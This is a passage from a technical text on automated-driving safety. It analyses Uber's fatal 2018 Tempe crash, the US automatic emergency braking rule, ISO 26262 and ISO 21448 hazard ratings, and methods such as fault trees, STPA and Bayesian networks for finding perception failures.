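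The designer's choice of threshold can also change q. In a 2019 driving-simulator experiment, participants encountered nine situations with an AEB system that tended towards false alarms, tended towards misses, or worked perfectly. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian. Participants who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than those in the other two groups. This gives designers of supervised systems another reason to prefer misses in minor situations, because misses keep drivers alert. Nine encounters don't show whether the effect lasts for months, and the effect is of no use without a supervising driver.

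### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash.

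Uber had designed the system to do all the driving on mapped routes, but an operator had to supervise it during tests. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The car approached at about 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed limit, on a dry road with streetlights. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. At the speed it was travelling, the car could have stopped in about 33 m by braking at 6 m/s². The table shows why it did not stop.

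| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
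| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane, parallel to the car.

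The sensors detected the woman, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Because the software misclassified the woman and lost her track, the car behaved for more than four seconds as if the sensors had missed her.

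### The second in which the car did not brake

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. There was some basis for fearing rear-end collisions, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not report how many of those followed needless braking.

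After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

Braking without the delay would not have prevented the crash. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began, and it needed about 27 m to stop at 7 m/s². Because the software limited how quickly braking could increase, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With a limit four times higher, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes. To avoid the crash by braking within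 its limits, the software needed to predict the woman's path earlier.

The car's original Volvo emergency brake might have done better. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was engaged, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

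### An operator who was not watching

Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but its software gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

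The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber's cars had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one.

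Uber's software behaved as if q were very small. If an operator misses every sudden hazard while looking down, and looks down 34% of the time, q is at least 0.34. With M = 100 and F = 1, the car should then brake at a probability of about 3%, compared with 50% at q = 0.01. A one-second delay serves the same purpose as a higher probability threshold, since the car brakes only after gathering more evidence.

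When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking system stayed enabled, and each car again carried two operators. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a software version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly at 88 m and braked in time.

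Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This supports improving perception instead of just moving a threshold, but the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop. At that speed, a car has more time to check an object before it has to brake.

### The US emergency braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a safety standard that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new passenger cars and light trucks from September 2029. Twenty carmakers had already promised in 2016 to fit low-speed AEB, and about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of AEB. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* argues that this is not enough, because most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h, which the promise did not cover. NHTSA estimates that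 the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In NHTSA's 2023 proposal, the driver also braked in the 62 mph test, and the limit without driver braking was 50 mph (80 km/h).

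The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, objects that higher speeds require much earlier braking, which could surprise drivers and lead to rear-end collisions, according to The Truth About Cars' *Auto Industry Group Pushes Back Against the NHTSA's Updated AEB Rules*. Higher speeds do require earlier braking. To stop just short of a stationary vehicle, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a must start braking when the collision is v/(2a) seconds away. At 8 m/s², that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h.

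When AEB has to decide earlier, it is less certain that the obstacle is real and in the way, and the driver is more likely to still brake or steer. A lower q raises the threshold, which supports the carmakers' position. But M rises with speed, because a car carries four times as much energy at 100 km/h as at 50 km/h, and a higher M lowers the threshold. Settling the dispute with this formula would require measurements of all these quantities.

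The rule also tests for false alarms. NHTSA proposed two such tests in 2023 and kept a false-activation requirement in the final rule. Track tests can reveal whether a system brakes for particular harmless objects, but not how often it will brake for shadows and guard rails over millions of kilometres.

Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and removed unnecessary wording, but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance went to court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

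On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. Preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had shown problems at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants substantial changes to the standard itself, because it expects cars to brake erratically without them, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

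NHTSA has also invited evidence on whether unexpected braking poses significant safety risks, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Such evidence would help estimate F for cars with a driver, but F would need to be estimated separately for unsupervised cars.

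## How hazard ratings change when the driver is removed

The probability q that no driver corrects a miss affects how readily a car should brake. Before building the system, engineers make a similar estimate, called controllability in ISO 26262, to help determine how much rigour a safety requirement needs. Removing the driver lowers controllability, so hazard ratings can rise even if the cameras and software stay the same.

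### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers begin a hazard analysis and risk assessment by listing driving situations, such as motorway driving in rain, and possible malfunctions, such as braking too late, too hard, without cause or not at all. Each combination of a situation and a malfunction that could hurt someone is a hazardous event, which engineers grade in three respects.

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
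|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, regardless of how often a part fails. An annex to ISO 26262 suggests E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, E3 for 1% to 10%, and E2 for less than 1%. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including other road users, to avert harm by reacting in time. The annex suggests C1 if at least 99% of them could do so (q ≤ 0.01), C2 if at least 90% could (q ≤ 0.1), and C3 if fewer could (q > 0.1).

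The three grades together give the rating. This is the part of the table for S2 and S3:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The rating in the table depends on the sum of the numbers after S, E and C. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard that can kill may therefore get QM if it arises rarely and people can easily control it.

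Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the car must brake for stationary vehicles in its path". They give the goal the highest rating the hazard received in any situation.

### The lorry on the motorway

Suppose a malfunction keeps a car from braking for a lorry that has broken down in a motorway lane. Analysts would choose S3, because hitting a lorry at 100 km/h can kill. They would choose E4 if they define the situation as motorway driving, because a car with a motorway assistant spends much of its time on motorways.

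With S3 and E4, the rating is B if nearly all drivers would brake or steer in time (C1), C if at least nine in ten would (C2), and D if fewer would (C3). A Level 4 car gets C3 because nobody inside has the task of reacting. The three cases involve the same lorry, speed and malfunction, and differ only in people's ability to avert the harm.

At Level 3, analysts can argue for a controllability grade better than C3 if a radar fails and the car requests a takeover early enough, but not if the system does not detect the failure. Martin, Tschabuschnig and Watzenig (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, expect that analysts may choose C3 because the driver does not have to monitor the road, which could in the worst case lead to a hazard rating of C or D.

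How analysts define the situation can affect the rating as much as whether there is a driver. If they narrow it to "a stationary vehicle in the car's own lane", it may take up less than 1% of driving time. Exposure then falls to E2, which lowers the rating at C3 from D to B, although the road is no safer.

C3 is also the highest class on the scale. In the Volvo test-track experiments, 28% of supervising drivers hit the object, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 19%, is above the 10% limit for C2. If drivers did as badly with the lorry, the supervised car would already be rated D. Removing the driver would then leave the rating unchanged, although the share of dangerous failures that end in a crash would rise from 28% to 100%.

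### Lane centring at every level

In a 2018 report for NHTSA, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues rated the hazards of automated steering at each SAE level. They considered 48 driving situations and kept the highest rating for each hazard. They assessed Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, treating inattention as foreseeable misuse.

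| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | B | D | D |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | B | D | D |
| The system steers the car out of its lane | D | D | D | D |

The last hazard is rated D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to react. Removing the driver raises the rating only for hazards that a driver could have controlled.

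ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for cars without a steering wheel or pedals, so Brewer and colleagues assumed C3 for Levels 4 and 5. They also assumed it for Level 3 and for inattentive Level 2 drivers. They advise presuming that a Level 2 driver is inattentive unless the car has a reliable way to check. The monitoring system would then need its own safety assessment, because the lower rating would depend on it.

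### What a higher rating demands

ISO 26262 sets targets for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. The target is below 10⁻⁷ per hour for goals rated B or C, and below 10⁻⁸ per hour for those rated D, or less than once in 100 million hours. For software rated D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A QM rating requires only the company's ordinary quality management.

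A higher rating often also comes with a different design. In a supervised car, a system that detects a fault can switch itself off and alert the driver. Engineers generally accept the sudden loss of adaptive cruise control if the car informs the driver, as Martin and colleagues point out, but they would consider it highly critical if a car suddenly lost the ability to drive itself after hours of automated driving.

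Without a driver, the car has to keep steering and braking after a fault, which engineers call fail-operational behaviour. Brewer and colleagues describe a design with three controllers, in which two can outvote a faulty one. A system that is allowed to shut down needs only two, since it can do so as soon as they disagree.

The steering and brakes have to meet the same requirement. Power steering that reverts to manual control after an electrical fault suits a supervised car but does not help when there is no driver to steer.

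### A hands-off feature rated QM

A low rating can lead developers to stop investigating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a February 2026 study by Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, examines this problem in a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road.

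In the study's example, the car is on a road that resembles a nearby motorway. The software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object.

Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. In place of a safety goal, they note that the hazard is not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. They then assess the feature under ISO 21448, again choose S2 and C2, and conclude that the remaining risk needs further assessment.

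The results differ because the SOTIF check leaves out exposure. Under ISO 26262, the low exposure of E2 lowers the rating to QM. In the SOTIF assessment, a rare situation stays on the list until engineers estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre.

The study gives two versions of the SOTIF rule. In one passage, a hazard needs further assessment if either S or C is above zero, but in the worked example both must be. The second version fits better with ISO 21448, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (ISO, 2022). A hazard at S0 injures nobody, and people can generally control one at C0, so neither should need further assessment. The hands-off example meets both versions of the rule.

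Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without establishing it, that the remaining risk is too high, to show what developers would then have to do. They conclude that the car must use different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is on an approved road. One of their illustrative requirements allows the software to misjudge the road once in ten hours, or once in 1,000 km at 100 km/h. Their example target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. To meet that target at the permitted error rate, no more than one misjudgement in 1,000 may lead to such an event. If drivers prevented 90% of these events, the target could still be met with one dangerous misjudgement in 100.

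### Being responsible and being able

The argument for rating such features QM is that the driver is responsible for the car and can therefore avert harm, so the system does not need much rigour.

The developer of a Level 2 system must still consider the hazard, even though the driver is responsible. ISO classifies switching on a system outside its operational design domain as misuse, even if the car has a function to prevent it. ISO 21448 requires developers to consider such misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee when the car offers the feature.

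The step from responsibility to ability is the weakest. A person can have a duty to prevent a crash without being able to do so in time, and controllability measures only the ability. The drivers who hit the object in the Volvo experiments were responsible for supervising, as was Uber's operator in Tempe. A hands-off driver is also at a disadvantage because the car has just indicated that the road is suitable. The driver is supposed to catch the software's mistake but may be relying on the same software to identify the road.

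ISO 21448 treats falling asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system as misuse. If a monitoring camera then fails to detect the inattentive driver, that is a functional insufficiency in addition to the one that put the car on the wrong path. Developers who rely on a camera to justify a good controllability grade therefore also have to know how often it fails.

The C2 rating in the Qualcomm study is based on the analysts' judgement, not on measurements of drivers. At C3, the hands-off hazard would rate A instead of QM. If the collision could also be fatal, which is plausible at motorway speeds, the hazard would rate B.

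Low rigour is not always enough, even when drivers can avert harm. At S2 and C2, the table gives QM for E1 and E2, A for E3 and B for E4, so a mistake that can happen during ordinary motorway driving would not qualify for QM. The stopped lorry is rated B even if 99% of drivers avoid it.

### The case for low ratings

Higher ratings add expense and development time, and can keep a useful feature out of cheaper cars. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, prevents crashes even if it sometimes fails to brake. Developers can reasonably ask for less rigour in preventing these failures than in preventing needless braking, which creates a new danger. Brewer and colleagues give a rating of D to unintended deceleration caused by a braking system.

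Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an assistance feature would prevent 30 crashes a year and cause five, and developers could eliminate those five by spending two more years on it. The delay would result in a net 50 more crashes. The improved version would then reduce crashes by only five more a year than the original, so it would take ten years to make up the loss.

This argument works best for features that leave the driver in charge of steering and speed. A hands-off system changes what the driver does and may make the driver less attentive, so developers must weigh its benefits against the crashes that drivers no longer prevent. They need evidence that the system prevents more crashes than it causes.

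The ASIL table rates only the hazard, so it doesn't account for such evidence. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO 21448 allows developers to argue from a "positive risk balance", in which the overall safety benefit outweighs any new risks. That is a better basis for accepting a feature than the claim that the driver is responsible.

### Why an ASIL does not cover every miss

Even if developers rate the failure to brake for the lorry at D and meet every resulting requirement, the car can still hit the lorry, because the rating covers only malfunctions. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) excludes a system's nominal performance, and the introduction to ISO 21448 states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe.

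A missed detection caused by low sun therefore falls outside the D-rated requirement, even though its severity, exposure and controllability may be the same as for one caused by a broken camera.

The limit for an unsupervised car is one severe miss in 200,000 hours. Even that is 500 times the rate of dangerous hardware failures that the ASIL D target allows, which is one in 100 million hours.

Software tests do not reliably catch perception defects either. A trained detector's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned from examples and only a little on decisions a programmer wrote, so engineers can test every condition in the code without ever showing the detector an overturned trailer.

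Analysts disagree about whether to assign an ASIL to the limits of sensors and algorithms. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) combines the two standards in one procedure but assigns ASILs only to hazards that result from failures. It handles sensor and algorithm limits separately, and for a generic Level 3 motorway system it identifies 59 potential triggering conditions related to these limits and another 22 related to foreseeable misuse.

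By contrast, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) ratings directly to the weaknesses of trained networks in Level 3 and 4 cars. They rate late detections C3 because no driver could override the system in time. They rate false obstacles C2 because a driver might regain control, but that reasoning fails in a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel.

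Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) ratings can help developers decide which weakness to work on first, but meeting the hardware and code requirements attached to a rating will not make a detector recognise a trailer. To improve recognition, developers need to find the conditions in which the detector fails and measure how often it fails. A limit on the rate of misses also reflects the driver's role more precisely than an ASIL, because the limit keeps getting stricter as drivers more often fail to intervene, even after the rating has reached D, the highest level.

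## Methods for analysing perception failures

A hazard rating shows how rigorously a hazard must be addressed, but not in which scenes a detector will fail. For a long time, safety analysts mainly asked which parts of a car could break and what would happen if they did. Learned perception can be wrong even when no part is broken, so analysts must also identify the scenes in which this will happen.

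Suppose a car is driving along a city street at 50 km/h at dusk, before the streetlights come on. A pedestrian in a dark coat is crossing its lane 60 m ahead. The camera, computer and brakes work, but the detector misses her, so the car holds its speed. An analysis before the car's release should have found this danger, and some methods are much more likely to find it than others.

### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

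A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and traces it back to possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must coincide. Suppose the camera fails once in 10 million hours, and the computer and the brake controller each fail once in 20 million hours. If any of these faults is enough to prevent braking, one of them will do so about once in 5 million hours.

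In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through the parts one by one, list how each can fail, and work out the effect on the car. A camera, for example, may deliver no image, a frozen image or a blurred one.

Neither method readily accounts for the missed pedestrian at dusk. A list of failed parts omits this case because no part has failed, and none of the detector's learned values has a failure mode of its own. Analysts can add "the detector misses a pedestrian" to the fault tree, but this event has no constant rate. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average may miss almost none by day but one in 50 of those wearing dark clothes at dusk.

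Molloy and McDermid point out that classical analysis looks for deviations from what the designers intended, but a learned detector is trained on examples, so nobody writes down explicitly what it should do in each case. They add that complete camera failures are now rare, while intermittent failures and processing errors are harder to control.

Fault trees still suit broken parts, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima have adapted them to perception by filling the boxes with patterns of errors over time. The two work backwards from the collision to its weakest precondition, the broadest condition that guarantees it. In the dusk example, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop, so it can travel for 44 m, or 3.2 seconds, before braking. At ten images a second, the box would read "the detector misses the pedestrian in the first 32 images". Where the exact condition is too hard to derive, Czarnecki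 and Kuwajima use a broader one, which overstates the danger but leaves out no dangerous case.

### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 makes the search for dangerous scenes a separate development step. Developers first describe the system and its operational design domain (ODD), identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, and estimate how often these will cause harm. If the risk is too high, they change the design. Otherwise, they test the system in known hazardous scenes, search for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk before release.

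The standard sorts scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The scene with the pedestrian at dusk starts out as unknown and hazardous. Once analysts find it, it becomes known, and developers can improve the detector or stop the car from driving at dusk.

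Analysts can work backwards from a hazardous behaviour to its possible causes, or forwards from a known condition, such as low light, to its effect on the car. Working forwards is good for checking consequences, but it finds few new conditions because it starts from the ones analysts already know.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions in a scene by whether they affect the camera image, the harm a collision would do, or both. The colour of a pedestrian's coat affects only the image, poor road grip affects only the harm, and the pedestrian's presence in the lane affects both. Analysts can therefore leave out the coat's colour when they work out how dangerous it is not to brake, and include it when they look for reasons the detector might miss the pedestrian. This reduces the number of combinations to analyse, which matters because six conditions with four values each already give 4,096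 scenes.

Molloy and McDermid's method, developed at the University of York, gives analysts prompts for identifying perception failures. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers devised to examine flows in pipes using guidewords such as "more" and "less". In perception, "omission" prompts analysts to consider a pedestrian missing from the world model, "commission" a shadow represented as a pedestrian, and "incorrect" a pedestrian placed in the wrong lane. Analysts then look for causes in the surroundings, the sensor and the learned model, such as a scene outside the model's intended use, an image that is too dim, or a model that fits its training data poorly.

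Molloy and McDermid demonstrated the method with a partial analysis of an automated lane-keeping system, covering both camera and radar. The method produces safety requirements for design and testing, not an error rate. They deliberately ignored the SAE level when listing possible sensor errors. A supervising driver doesn't affect whether the camera misses a pedestrian, only what happens afterwards.

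Once analysts have a list of conditions, they need to know how bad each must get before the car becomes dangerous. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* (Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation by shortening the range of a lidar, as fog or snow would, on a car with a top speed of 80 km/h. The car behaved safely with a range of 45 m or more. At 30 m, the rate of hazardous behaviour was 66%, and at 20 m it was 100%.

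Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assumed that severe reductions in range are rarer than mild ones. Under this assumption, a range of 20 m contributed almost three times as much risk as one of 15 m, so the shortest range did not carry the highest risk. To check this assumption, developers would need weather records for the places where the car will drive. They also have to degrade all the sensors at once, since real fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time.

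### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw the system as loops in which controllers send commands and receive feedback. They then look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation even if every component works.

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a Level 4 car near pedestrians, in a joint project with Volkswagen. Their procedure fits the dusk example closely:

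1. Name the loss and the hazard. Here the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car comes too close to a pedestrian. It can do so by failing to stop for someone in its lane or by leaving its lane towards someone nearby.
2. Draw the control diagram.
3. Find unsafe commands. Guidewords cover commands that are missing, wrong, too early, too late, too long or too short. In the dusk example, the motion controller gives no brake command.
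4. Explain how each unsafe command could arise. The controller may have had no reason to brake because perception reported an empty lane.
5. Look for circumstances on the road that could cause this. Graubohm and colleagues give the example of low sun that blinds a sensor. Dusk would be another.

The researchers found 14 unsafe commands and set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote operator. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. Of these, 48 had causes unrelated to SOTIF, typically a failed control unit or a broken data connection. They linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions played a part in more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. A designer who improves detection in dim light may therefore remove one trigger from dozens of scenarios, but other triggers could still cause each of them.

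In the control diagram for a supervised car, the driver is a controller above the automation, with a separate view of the road through the windscreen and separate commands through the pedals and steering wheel. The diagram for an unsupervised car has no such controller. For a supervised car, analysts therefore also have to examine the driver's mistakes. A driver may see a pedestrian and still not brake, believing the car will, as happened in the Volvo test-track experiments.

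The Level 4 diagram by Graubohm and colleagues contains no driver, and the remote operator is the only person who can send driving commands. Removing the driver eliminates many human errors, but it also eliminates the only feedback that doesn't pass through the car's sensors. A remote operator normally watches the road through the car's own cameras, and so sees the same dim picture after a short delay.

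Analysts using STPA must supply the hazards at the start, because the method does not discover them. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if analysts overlook one kind of hazardous behaviour, the analysis also misses every unsafe command and triggering condition behind it. Critics have compared the later steps to random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues disagree, because each step starts from a specific command and a specific place in the diagram. They concede that nobody can yet check how thorough such an analysis is or how well it scales, and their 103 scenarios came from a single hazard.

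### Models that join faults and insufficiencies

Sorting out the 48 scenarios makes the SOTIF analysis manageable, but a fault and an insufficiency can act together. Suppose one of the car's headlamps is out in 1% of drives at dusk and 30% of pedestrians wear dark clothes. The table gives invented probabilities that the detector misses a pedestrian.

| | Dark clothes | Light clothes |
|---|---|---|
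| Both headlamps work | 2% | 0.1% |
| One headlamp is out | 20% | 1% |

The detector misses 0.73% of pedestrians at dusk. A headlamp is out in about 9% of these misses, and in most of those cases the pedestrian also wears dark clothes. An analysis that assumes working headlamps would leave out this 9%. An analysis limited to faults would include the headlamp failure but not show that it matters mainly for people in dark clothes.

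A Bayesian network does this calculation for many causes at once. Each node stands for a variable, such as the light, the clothing or the state of a headlamp. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table showing how probable each of its values is, given its causes. Analysts can calculate forwards from a condition to the chance of a miss, or backwards from a miss to its likely causes.

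*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes such a network for lidar. Experts drew the arrows, for example from weather to road condition and from there to reflections and misses. The probabilities came from about 20,000 labelled instances recorded by a car with four lidars, mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. The network divides the car's surroundings into cells of 20 m by 10 m, each with its own probability tables. Misses were considerably more common when objects were largely hidden behind others, especially far from the car.

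Their network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72% to 76%, depending on which condition was known. This accuracy is hard to interpret, because if a lidar missed a quarter of all objects, always predicting "detected" would be right 75% of the time. Adee and colleagues warn that the test data resembled the training data, since the car had recorded both in the same places. They also warn that rare conditions such as tunnel lighting supply too few examples. Dusk would raise the same problem, because it lasts only a short part of each day. The network has no node for a broken part, but one could be added.

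Other researchers have combined the fault tree with an event tree, which starts from an event and branches according to what happens next. Patel and colleagues list this combination among the methods that extend established hazard analysis to SOTIF. In a supervised car, the event "the detector misses the pedestrian" would lead to a branch for whether the driver brakes. Without a driver, that branch disappears, and every later branch becomes more likely by the same factor.

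### Japan's perception disturbances

The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) derives its test scenes from the physics of the sensors. It distinguishes disturbances in perception, in traffic and in the vehicle's own motion. Some perception disturbances come from the car, for instance when a heavy load tilts a sensor or a bicycle rack covers it. Others come from outside, such as those caused by dirt, light or blind spots. The argument for starting from physics is that traffic can produce endlessly many scenes, but light, radio waves and infrared pulses follow only a few principles.

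For cameras, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2025) models hidden objects, overexposure and loss of contrast, as with the dark coat at dusk. Engineers combine such a disturbance with a traffic scene, and the car must still avoid a collision. Version 4.0, which JAMA put online in December 2025, added scenes with pedestrians and cyclists.

JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026, English edition) limits the evaluation of collision avoidance to events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If an event is foreseeable but not preventable, the car only has to reduce the harm.

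JAMA uses a model of a competent and careful driver to decide what is preventable, even when the car has no driver. In the 2022 version, this driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving a danger and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². At 50 km/h, such a driver needs about 27 m to stop. JAMA chose these values for encounters between vehicles, but if they also hold for pedestrians, a collision with someone 60 m ahead is preventable and one with someone who steps out 15 m ahead is not. The model only covers what happens after the driver perceives the danger, so it cannot be used to determine how far away a careful person would notice a dark coat at dusk.

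The physical approach is most useful when a sensor receives a poor signal. It helps less when the network fails to recognise an object in a sharp, well-exposed image, such as an overturned trailer in bright daylight, because optics does not determine what the network has learned.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) also provides a scenario-based framework. Its guidance applies only to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, so developers of city robotaxis need other guidance for scenarios such as a pedestrian at dusk.

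### A safety case for a perception component

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues found that such arguments often lack a link between claims about the car and claims about its components. For example, one earlier template included the sample claims that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it did not connect the second claim to the first.

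Salay and colleagues supply the link by treating the permitted crash probability as a budget and dividing it among hazards:

P(crash) ≤ r + Σ cᵢmᵢeᵢ.

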